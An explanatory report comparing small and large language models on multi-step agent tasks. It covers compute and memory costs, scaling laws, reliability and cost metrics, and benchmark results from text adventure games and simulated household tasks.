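# Can small language models match large ones on multi-step tasks?

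## What model size is, what it costs, and what counts as a multi-step task

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters, until the predictions are good. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, so a 3B model has three billion. Models available in 2026 range from a few hundred million parameters to more than a trillion. Many now work as agents, taking a series of actions, such as calling a booking service or moving around a simulated house, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Whether a small model can do this as well as a large one, perhaps with better training or help from the software around it, determines who can run a capable agent, on what hardware and at what price.

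A model has to fit in memory to run. In the common 16-bit number format, each parameter takes two bytes. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lists 8.1 GB for the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and 16.4 GB for the 8B version, and half as much at 8 bits. These figures exclude the memory that holds the text in progress. Many laptops have enough memory for models of this size. A 300B model at 16 bits needs about 600 GB, or eight of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 data-centre processors. Compression can go below 8 bits per parameter. *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B*, an announcement from Liquid AI, which builds small models, gives a footprint under 2.5 GB for a 2.6B agent model that runs on laptops and phones. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 300M-parameter model for personal devices, lists faster responses, lower cloud bills, privacy and offline use as reasons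 to run models on such devices.

It is harder to say how far such models trail the ones in data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. A year later the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That was one point below two open models of 753B and 1.7 trillion parameters. There is no agreed upper limit for "small", and a model's exact parameter count matters more than the label. *Less Is More* (2026), an engineering account of putting models into a phone app, sets the limit at 3B. This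 report uses "small" for models up to about 10B, which excludes Qwen 3.8 27B.

### Parameters, active parameters and compute

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 670B parameters in total and 37B active, according to Epoch AI. The total count determines how much memory a model needs, and the active count determines most of the arithmetic, so a mixture-of-experts model can need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic per token. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, which is small enough for a laptop, has 8B parameters in total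 and about 1B active.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard estimates of that arithmetic. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N more operations. The total is about 6N operations per training token, or 6ND for D tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in these formulas is the number of active parameters.

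A model with fewer parameters therefore uses less compute per token, but not necessarily less per task. Suppose a 3B model writes 40,000 tokens to finish a task, because it reasons at length before every action and retries failed actions. It uses 2 × 3 billion × 40,000, or 2.4 × 10^14, operations. A dense 300B model that finishes the same task in 400 tokens uses 2 × 300 billion × 400, which is also 2.4 × 10^14.

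The small model probably needs more computation than that. Kaplan and colleagues' full formula has a second term for attention, through which each new token draws on all the earlier ones, and this term grows with the length of the text. Its ratio to 2N is the number of earlier tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network). For a standard 3B model 2,560 numbers wide, the two terms are equal at about 31,000 tokens of history. Attention would add about 65% to the computation over a run of 40,000 tokens, but a negligible amount over the 300B model's 400 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues could leave the term out because their texts were mostly 1,024 tokens long. Agents accumulate much longer histories, and newer models are designed to limit the added computation. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, 22 of the 30 layers use short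 convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens, and eight use attention.

Even when the two models use the same number of operations, they differ in how easy they are to run. The 3B model needs about 6 GB for its weights, a hundredth of what the 300B model needs. But it would take about three minutes to generate 40,000 tokens at 220 tokens a second, the speed Liquid AI gives for its 2.6B model on an Apple M5 Max.

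### What the scaling laws predict

Much of the case for large models goes back to experiments on how prediction improves with scale. These experiments measure loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. Given enough data, doubling the parameters reduced loss by about 5%. They concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models and relatively little into more text.

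Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised that advice after training more than 400 models, from 70M to over 16B parameters. They fitted the formula that became the standard one:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the training runs.

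With a fixed training budget C = 6ND, a larger model trains on less data, so one penalty shrinks as the other grows. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss and setting its derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best balance, where aA/N^a = bB/D^b. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then changes with compute as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). The fitted values of a and b are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to zero and the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter.

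Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70B model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier 280B model trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher averaged 60.0%. The smaller model scored higher because Gopher had been trained on too little text.

The formula predicts only average loss. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, yet scored lower in four of the 57 exam subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. An average over millions of tokens can improve while predictions of the few tokens that decide a particular answer do not. Average loss is an even weaker guide to performance on multi-step tasks, since a single wrong command may outweigh hundreds of well-predicted words. *Predicting Large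 Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that even the formula's predictions of loss became less accurate as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it had to predict.

### Why small models now see so much data

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio when only training compute counts. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both training and use. It fixes a training budget (6ND) and an inference budget (2Nk, where k is the number of attempts at each question), which allows a smaller model more attempts. On a synthetic test of multi-step arithmetic, a 37M-parameter model trained far past 20 tokens per parameter reached 57.9%. With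 the same two budgets, the best model trained near that ratio, which had 901M parameters, reached 18.4%.

That result is limited because all the models had under a billion parameters and the tests were simple. A question also counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and the 37M model had about 27 attempts to the larger model's one. Scoring this way suits problems where a checker can pick out the right answer, but it suits an agent much less when its first attempt has already changed something.

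Developers had moved in the same direction well before this analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in openly downloadable models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. In the table below, the figures down to Kimi K2 come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from the models' developers.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
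|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70B | 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-7B (2023) | 7B | 7B | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 70B | 70B | 15 trillion | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 670B | 37B | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,000B | 32B | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B (2026) | 2.69B | 2.69B | 34 trillion | about 12,600 |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B (2026) | 0.3B | 0.3B | 4.1 trillion | about 13,700 |

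By the 6ND rule, LFM2.5-2.6B took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train and Chinchilla about 5.9 × 10^23. The 2026 model thus used nearly as much training compute as the 2022 one, though it has a twenty-sixth of the parameters and needs roughly a twenty-sixth of the compute to generate each token. We can therefore infer little about a model's training compute from its small size. Training a small model on more data has a limit, because more data shrinks only the third term of the loss formula. The penalty A/N^a remains however long training lasts, so a small model should still have a higher average loss than a large one trained on equally good data. Experiments are needed to measure how much this difference affects performance on tasks.

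### The agent loop

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt what they do next. In their account an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that writes its prompts, runs its tools, keeps its records and calls it again after each step.

For example, a model in a simulated house might be told to put a clean cup in the kitchen cupboard and the milk in the fridge. The harness gives the model this instruction and a description of the kitchen, which mentions a sink, a fridge and a closed cupboard but no cup. The model gets a description only of the room it is in, so it has to search. It writes a command to open the cupboard. The simulator carries out the command and returns a line of text, which the harness adds to the record before calling the model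 again. Some commands later, the model finds the cup in the bedroom with the last of the milk in it. If the model then empties the cup into the sink to wash it, it can no longer complete the task, although the simulator will keep accepting commands. The simulator checks where the cup and the milk are only at the end and awards one point or none, so a run with nineteen sensible commands and one that ruins the task scores the same as a run of nonsense.

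An exam question has none of these features. All the information is on the page, and one wrong answer does not affect the next. Success in the house depends on the chance of getting a single step right (step accuracy) and the number of steps a model can chain before an error becomes likely (horizon length). Formatting errors matter too, because the harness has to read each command and may reject one over a stray bracket that a person would ignore. *Less Is More* reports that small models asked for output in JSON, a strict data format, may wrap it in extra markup, translate the field names, break off partway, or return valid JSON with the wrong contents. Large cloud models almost always return valid JSON when given the same prompt.

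The harness can also make the task easier. Some environments list the commands that would work at that moment, called admissible actions, so the model can choose one instead of composing its own. Worked examples in the prompt and a generous step limit help too. An agent's score therefore depends on the model, its training and the harness together, and a comparison of model sizes means little if only the small model was given the list of commands.

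### What "match" can mean

The simplest meaning of "match" is an equal score on one test. Composite scores complicate this, because two models can reach the same total with different scores on the component tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B equalled versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 on its overall index. On agentic tasks, the 27B model scored 55 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. On a test that rewards factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses, the 27B model scored far lower, at −42 against −10. The agentic score may be more relevant for a household robot, and the factual knowledge score for a research assistant.

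The claim that a small model matches a large one is stronger when the tasks are unfamiliar to both. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation) or on its own attempts in a single simulator, and the result may equal a large model there but fail in a house with different rooms and commands. A large model tested zero-shot has had no training or examples for the task. Comparing the two on the small model's training task is also useful, since a company with one fixed workflow may need only the specialized model.

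Reliability over repeated runs is a further demand, and average scores hide it. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure written pass^k, the chance that all of k runs at the same task succeed. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. If an agent completes a task in c of n trials, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k),

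averaged over tasks, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that succeeds in 8 trials out of 10 has a pass@2 of 98% and a pass^2 of 62%.

Over 20 runs, the share of tasks a model solves at least once can be far higher than its chance of solving a task every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol at 86.79%. But its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, averaged over the tasks, was 10.93%, compared with 22.00% for GPT-5.6-sol and 47.53% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Models also rank differently on average single-run success than on reliability. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single-run success and second on reliability. The 27B model would therefore match GPT-5.6-sol for someone who wants one good draft and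 can discard the rest, but not for someone who wants refunds processed correctly every time.

The last sense is economic. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the expected cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

In a hypothetical example, a small model that costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $0.08 per solved task, while a large model that costs $0.12 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $0.15. These figures leave out the cost of detecting failures. If checking each attempt costs $0.10, the small model costs $0.48 per solved task and the large model about $0.28.

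The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed one leaves nothing to repair, which holds for arithmetic problems and resettable simulators. Applying it to an average over a whole test set can be misleading. If a small model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50% and the formula puts its cost at $0.04, even though more attempts would never solve the second half. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost of each problem separately, so that a success rate of zero makes the cost infinite, and by letting a human expert take over wherever that is cheaper.

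By their figures, for models from 2024 and early 2025, the cheapest option depended on the task. For two-digit addition, Llama-3.1-8B cost about a four-hundredth as much as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, relying on Llama-3.1-8B with an expert in reserve cost $15.33 per problem, compared with $2.03 for relying on the reasoning model o3-mini. These prices are now out of date. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models falls five- to tenfold a year. A large model that is the more expensive option for a task today may therefore be the cheaper one next year, unless small models become cheaper or better at the same rate.

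## Text games and household tasks: scores by model size

A fair comparison of model sizes requires testing many models in the same harness, with the same help. Text adventure games make this fairly easy. The player reads a description of a place, types a short command such as "open fridge" and reads the result, so a model needs neither a camera nor a programming interface. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) collects 122 of these games. The latest version of the study covers 76 configurations, each a language model with a particular reasoning setting.

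The prompt tells the model that it is playing a text game, should aim for the highest score and should answer with a single short phrase. It also suggests typing "help" when stuck. It contains no worked examples, strategy or list of admissible actions. Each run lasts at most 100 steps. Almost every configuration played each game five times. A game's score is the highest the model reached during the run, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score is the plain average over the 122 games.

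### The five collections

The games come from five existing collections. Ten are cooking games from TextWorld, in which the player must read a recipe, find the ingredients and prepare them as directed. The easiest has one room and one ingredient, and the hardest has 12 rooms and three ingredients. The player earns a point for each sub-goal. Known solutions average about 14 commands.

TextWorldExpress, a faster program for running similar games, supplies 16 games. Nine are versions of Simon Says, which Cui and colleagues added to check basic competence. In the simplest version, the game gives a command at every turn and the model only has to repeat it. In the harder versions, the game lists 10, 50 or 100 commands at the start, and the model has to type them in order. Each correct command earns a point, and a mistake restarts the game.

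ALFWorld is a simulated household. The 12 games used here cover six kinds of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. In one game, the player must heat an apple and then put it in the fridge. The player can carry only one object at a time and scores either one point at the end or zero. Solutions average about six commands, the fewest of any collection.

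ScienceWorld has 30 tasks based on primary-school science, such as melting lead or finding out whether a material conducts electricity. In one recorded game, the player starts near a kitchen, but the lead is in a metal pot in the workshop. The player has to find it and heat it, for example in the kitchen oven or the workshop's blast furnace. Solutions average 42 commands, and intermediate steps earn points. Some actions make a task impossible until the player resets the game.

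Jericho consists of 54 games written for human players. They include the well-known *Zork I*, a horror story (*Anchorhead*) and a game about an office worker's morning (*9:05*). Players earn points as they progress through the story. Some games take 17 commands to finish and others more than 500, so 100 steps are often too few to finish. A player who followed a walkthrough, a published list of the right commands, would average 58.2 after 100 steps.

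Every game counts equally in the overall score. Jericho therefore makes up 44% of it and ALFWorld only 10%.

### Scores within two model families

Size comparisons are most reliable within a family, because models from the same developer and generation are more alike in other ways. The table shows two families from Cui and colleagues' results. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models reasoned before each command, with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models, from releases 3.1 and 3.2, answered directly.

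The last column gives the gain in overall score per tenfold increase in total parameters, measured from the row above:

gain = (S2 − S1) / log10(N2/N1)

S1 and S2 are the scores of the smaller and larger model, and N1 and N2 are their parameter counts. For example, Qwen3.5 gained 16.0 points from 9B to 27B, a threefold increase in size. Dividing 16.0 by log10(3), which is 0.477, gives about 34 points per tenfold increase in size.

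| Model | TextWorld | TextWorld-Express | ALFWorld | Science-World | Jericho | All 122 games | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.0 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 37.7 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 1.8 | 19.1 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 72.6 | 18.3 | 47.4 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 92.0 | 86.1 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 7.7 | 46.5 | 34 |
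| Qwen3.5 122B (10B active) | 91.5 | 83.4 | 63.3 | 76.5 | 7.6 | 46.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.4 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 50.3 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 2.3 | 13.9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.6 | 81.9 | 8.3 | 51.9 | 5.3 | 32.0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90.9 | 79.2 | 31.7 | 51.8 | 6.1 | 36.4 | 6 |

Between 2B and 27B, doubling the size of a Qwen3.5 model added roughly 10 to 14 points. Llama gained much less, about 4 points per doubling (13 per tenfold increase) over its whole range. The highest overall score in the study was 64.2, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Qwen3.5 9B scored a little under half of that, and Qwen3.5 4B a little under a third.

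Qwen3.5 scores change little with model size among the smallest and largest models. The 0.8B model's overall score of 0.7 probably doesn't reflect any skill, because the lowest-ranked models all scored exactly 10.3 on one Jericho game, *Adventure*, which suggests that almost any play earns those points. Microsoft's 14B Phi-3-medium also scored 0.7 overall.

Neither total nor active parameter count alone predicts the scores. The 122B model scored about the same as the 27B model, although it has only 10B active parameters and so does less arithmetic per token. It does about as much arithmetic per token as the 9B model but scored 16 points higher. Other pairs in the study show that the active count matters too. Qwen3 32B, a dense model, scored 34.3, while Qwen3 30B, with 3B active parameters, scored 22.9. Qwen3.6 27B scored 45.9, while Qwen3.6 35B, also with 3B active parameters, scored 36.4.

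The choice of games is also part of the reason scores level off at larger model sizes. Qwen3.5 27B averaged 77 over the 68 games outside Jericho. About three quarters of the points it missed were in Jericho, where the 122B model did no better. Llama's scores level off in some sets of games but not others. The 405B model, which is dense, beat the 70B model by 25 points in TextWorld and 23 in ALFWorld, but gained nothing in ScienceWorld and did slightly worse in TextWorldExpress.

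A model with a high average can also do poorly on the hardest game. Qwen3.5 27B scored 100 on eight of the ten cooking games and 90.9 on the ninth, but only 29.1 on the hardest, which has 12 rooms and three ingredients. Most of the top ten models in the study scored 100 on that game.

### The late jump in ALFWorld

Later work on small agents often uses ALFWorld. On this benchmark, Qwen3.5 scored 0 at 4B parameters, 18.3 at 9B and 75.0 at 27B. Llama scored 0 at sizes up to 8B and only 31.7 at 405B. Of the twelve open models in the study with up to 10B parameters, only Qwen3.5 9B completed any ALFWorld tasks.

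The way ALFWorld responds to mistakes is a more likely cause of these zeros than length, since the solutions are so short. The other collections usually give a reason when a command fails, but ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" whatever the reason, and it accepts only exact phrasings. If a model tries to put the apple in the fridge and gets that reply, it may have used the wrong words, the fridge may be shut, or the apple may still be on the table. The model has to test these possibilities one at a time and remember the results.

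All-or-nothing scoring also makes the jump look steeper than the underlying improvement. In ScienceWorld, where partial progress counts, Qwen3.5 4B scored 27.9.

Each model played twelve games five times, for 60 attempts. The 9B model succeeded in 11, the 27B model in 45 and the 122B model in 38. The difference between the 9B and 27B models is far too large to be due to chance. The 122B model's lower score than the 27B model's could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that the 122B model is worse at household tasks.

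### Large models with small scores

Some models scored far below others of their size:

- Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, scored 10.3, about the same as Llama 3.2 3B.
- Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, has 141B parameters, of which 39B are active. It scored 3.7, just above Llama 3.2 1B.
- DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671B parameters and 37B active, scored 12.4, less than Llama 3.1 8B.
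- DeepSeek's 70B distilled model scored 8.4. DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3 70B on R1's outputs, and Llama 3.3 70B itself scored 32.8.

The last case matters most for small models because distillation is one of the main ways to improve them. The model scored 24 points lower after its developer trained it on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. The test itself may have put the model at a disadvantage, so the drop does not prove that the training damaged its ability to play.

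The reasoning cap may have lowered the scores of R1 and its distilled version. Both learned to reason at length, often for thousands of tokens, but were limited to 1,024 per command, so they may have run out before choosing a command. The cap explains at most some of these scores, because the Qwen3.5 models had the same cap, and phi-4 and Mixtral did not reason separately at all. The cap's usual effect is hard to estimate. OpenAI's o3 scored 54.8 at low reasoning effort and 58.7 at medium, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.5 with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and 52.1 with none.

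Another is output format. The harness sends a model's whole response to the game unedited, so a model that adds an explanation or a second command may fail even if its plan is good. Cui and colleagues found that recent Claude models often kept writing after their first command, inventing what happened next in the game and then treating it as fact. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 478 of 1,100 responses, and its average score on comparable Jericho runs fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Cui and colleagues therefore gave the affected Claude models a tool for submitting one command at a time, which none of the open models had.

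It is unclear how many open models have similar trouble. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored zero even on the Simon Says games that require only copying a command, which looks more like a formatting problem than an inability to play. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8,200 tokens per game in TextWorldExpress, compared with 1,800 for Qwen3.5 27B. This could mean that it writes too much or that it takes many more steps without making progress. Phi-4's games ran to only about 1,900 tokens, so wordiness is unlikely to explain its score.

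Training also differs between models of equal size. Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, scored 4.6 and 13.9. Even within a family, a developer may train each size on different data or distil only the smaller ones. These problems make the gain per tenfold increase in size uncertain. They are less likely to change the ranking within Qwen3.5, where no model up to 27B scored lower than a smaller one in any of the five collections.

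### Repeated failures and absent objects

Scores don't show how small models fail. Cui and colleagues wrote two programs that search the game records for particular mistakes.

One program counts repetition as a failure when the model keeps trying exactly the same command after a clear error message. It also counts commands in a loop, where the model repeats the same sequence despite repeated negative feedback. Rewording a failed command does not count, because the model may reasonably be trying to find a phrasing that the game accepts.

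The other program checks for attempts to use objects that are not there. It replays each game and compares the model's commands with the contents of the simulated world. The object may never have existed, may no longer exist, or may be in a room the model has left. In one ScienceWorld game, for instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet walked from the workshop to the kitchen and then tried to pick up a red wire that was still on the workshop table.

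Most of the ten highest-ranked models made between 4 and 8 of these mistakes per game, while the median over all 76 configurations was 32. Within Qwen3.5, the average was about 120 at 0.8B and 2B, 79 at 4B, 45 at 9B and 21 at 27B. The totals can exceed the 100 steps of a game, so some steps must count more than once. The rate of mistakes rose almost steadily down the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orders.

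This correlation partly reflects how the games work. A model that finishes in 15 steps has no time to repeat itself, while one that gets stuck can keep doing so for another 85. Some models fail without making many of these mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 21 per game, about as many as Qwen3.5 27B, but scored roughly a quarter as much. Neither program can detect a command that is valid but pointless, because in an unfamiliar game it looks the same as sensible exploration.

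Weaker models do tend to repeat themselves. Cui and colleagues also labelled mistakes by hand in seven difficult games. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the four configurations they examined, ignored feedback about 25 times per game, and the non-reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 5 times. In *Zork I*, Haiku typed "pray" 36 times after a hint that prayers may be answered if you pray enough.

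A model that keeps repeating itself is also unlikely to benefit from more steps. When Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps instead of 100, the best of them gained up to 16.4 points in Jericho. Models that had repeated failed commands more often in the easier games tended to gain less, with a rank correlation of −0.82. None of the seven was an open model of known size, so this is only indirect evidence that a higher step limit will not make up for a small model's tendency to repeat itself.

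### Long games and remembered walkthroughs

Jericho is the only collection on which the best models still score well below the maximum. In an earlier abstract of *TALES*, the top agents scored below 15% on these games. In the latest version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 24.9 within 100 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 20.0. With 500 steps they reached 66.9 and 57.0, while following a walkthrough would earn 95.8. Both models used the highest reasoning setting. Only these two played for 500 steps, so small models can be compared with them only at 100 steps, where Qwen3.5 9B scored 3.5.

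Part of the frontier models' success comes from memory. Fans have written about these games for decades, and walkthroughs are easy to find online. On the first step of *Zork I*, the summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included "I know the classic walkthrough". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earlier mentioned a grue, a monster from *Zork*, before one had appeared in the game's text.

Memory alone was not enough for older models, though. According to Cui and colleagues, they would begin a remembered sequence but fall into unproductive loops after a death or other surprise. GPT-6 Astra was better at returning to the sequence and completing it. It can also solve puzzles that it probably does not remember. In *Break-In*, a much less documented game outside the suite, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At step 177, the model connected a red hat with a rooster's comb. It later put on the hat, and the cockerel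 let it in.

Jericho scores therefore depend on at least two abilities, recall and planning. Larger models usually hold more factual knowledge, so they can probably remember more of a walkthrough that runs to several hundred commands. Some of the rise from 1.8 at 4B to 7.7 at 27B may come from better recall rather than better planning, and we can't separate the two using these scores. TextWorld generates its cooking games automatically, so recall is less likely to explain the 54-point difference between 4B and 27B on those games.

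### What a hint is worth

All these scores come from a prompt that doesn't explain how the game works, so the model has to discover this itself. Other projects often put more information in their prompts. To measure the effect, Cui and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on the TextWorld cooking games with the kinds of information that four of these projects provide. The model received no training for the games.

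| Information added to the prompt | TextWorld score |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Forms of the available commands | 32% |
| Forms of the commands and rules of the game | 28% |
| Admissible actions at each step | 39% |

Two of the four projects supply both the command forms and the rules, and their versions both scored 28%. One of the rules, for example, is that cooking is possible only in the kitchen. The score was slightly lower with the rules than without them, probably by chance, since the test used only ten games. Providing the list of admissible actions more than doubled the score.

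Qwen3 8B's 21-point gain from the list is much larger than the 8 points Llama gained on the same games by going from 3B to 8B. The strongest models already score 100 without the list, so giving it to every model would shrink their lead over Qwen3 8B from 82 points to 61. A study that supplies the list will therefore find a smaller effect of size than a study that doesn't, even if both test the same models.

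Giving a model the command forms is more realistic than giving it a list of admissible actions. The command forms are usually available through "help", and a business that connects a model to its booking system would normally supply instructions, so a small model that needs a manual is still useful. But the environment has to compute the list of admissible actions from its hidden state, and most real systems offer nothing like it.

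### Household tasks through a camera

In text games, the model also doesn't have to recognise objects by sight. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can play household simulations through a camera. EmbodiedBench is a common test of this. Its household part has 300 tasks in six groups of 50, with a limit of 30 steps, according to *BrainMem* (2026). *RoboAgent* (2026) lists success rates of 56.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested zero-shot, and 50.0% for Vlaser, a specialised 8B model.

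*UniETP* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that EmbodiedBench, where the scores look close, reveals what the house contains, because the agent's options include going to every possible object. On the paper's own benchmark, Vlaser 8B succeeded in 11% of tasks in the easiest mode, while Qwen3.5 4B, a general model half its size, succeeded in 41%.

Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 536 tasks in four simulators, and the average scene has seven rooms and 210 objects. The model sees through a camera on the agent's head and chooses actions such as opening a drawer, while the simulator takes care of the physical movements. Three modes vary how much help it gets:

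- In the easiest mode, the model receives a list of every object in the scene and can travel directly to any of them. Labelled boxes mark the objects in view, and one command can cover a whole procedure such as heating a potato.
- In the middle mode, the list includes only rooms and furniture. The model has to search for smaller things and heat the potato step by step.
- In the hardest mode, the model knows only the rooms and has to mark the position of each object in the image itself.

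In the easiest mode, Qwen3.5 succeeded in 41% of tasks at 4B and 59% at 9B. Qwen3.6 27B, from the following release, succeeded in 66%, and the best model in 76%. In the middle mode, the 4B model succeeded in 11%, the 9B in 14%, the 27B in 21% and the best model in 35%. The 9B model's score thus fell from about three quarters of the best model's to two fifths. Larger models also scored higher in two other families. Google's Gemma 4 rose from 27% in its E4B version to 64% at 31B in the easiest mode, and InternVL3.5 rose from 21% at 8B to 34% at 38B.

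In the easiest mode, Xu and colleagues closed the gap by training Qwen3.5 4B on about 9,000 further tasks in other scenes. Its success rate rose from 41% to 68%, slightly above that of the untrained 27B model. Some of the gain carried over to simulators and task types left out of training. When they left out one simulator, AI2-THOR, success there still rose from 23% to 44% on one group of task types and from 31% to 38% on the other. In a separate run, they included AI2-THOR but left out the second group of task types, about a third of the total, and success on that group in AI2-THOR rose from 31% to 49%. Training on everything gave 59% for the first group and 54% for the second.

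### Whether perception or planning fails

Xu and colleagues' results give evidence of both problems. Scores drop steeply from the easiest mode to the middle one because the procedures are longer and the agent has to search. Many runs in the middle mode ended at the step limit with the agent still looking for its target. Having to recognise objects in the image does not explain the drop, since both modes provide the labelled boxes. However, models also did badly when they had to pick out one particular object, such as the dirty cup among several cups. In the easiest mode, the best model completed only 50% of those tasks, and Qwen3.5 4B completed 24%. Qwen3.6 27B also had trouble seeing whether its actions had worked. When the simulator stopped reporting success or failure, the model's overall success rate fell from 66% to 48%.

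A more direct test holds perception constant and changes only the planning. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5 at 4B, 9B and 27B on 134 ALFWorld tasks played from camera images. None of the models had been trained for the tasks. In the basic version, the model received each image and chose the next action.

The other versions have two phases. In the first, the model explores while a harness records where it has looked and builds a short list of facts. The harness adds a fact, such as the apple being in the fridge, only after several views or a successful interaction. The second phase uses only that list to make a plan. Either the model reasons through the plan in writing, or a search program builds it using the model's suggestions. The program has rules for what each action requires and changes, so it blocks impossible actions and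 compares many possible sequences.

| Model | Acts directly from images | Writes a plan from the facts | Search program plans from the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.5% | 5.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.0% | 10.8% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 26.9% | 16.9% | 95.5% |

The 4B model had therefore collected adequate facts in at least 90.3% of tasks, since no plan could have succeeded without them. Given the same facts, it wrote a working plan for only 5.6% of tasks. Planning was by far the larger obstacle for both the 4B and 27B models. Both parts of the search program were necessary. The 27B model scored 32.3% when the program only blocked impossible actions and 29.2% when it only searched.

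People had to write the simulator's rules in a formal language, and the harness took each goal from the benchmark's own formal description. Few real homes or offices have either, so the comparison does not show that a 4B model can run a household with a little help. The harness also organised how the model inspected the scene, so the result is weak evidence of how well a small model perceives a scene when it has to decide for itself what to inspect. *DualWorldBench* (2026) found that, in delivery-planning tasks, text input was easier overall and planning from images alone was much harder for weaker models.

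Even so, size mattered far less when the program did the planning. The 4B model with the program beat the 27B model acting directly by 63 percentage points. In VirtualHome, a simulator with simpler tasks, the 4B model with the program completed 94.5% of tasks, compared with 62.5% for the 27B model and 5.5% for the 4B model when they acted directly.

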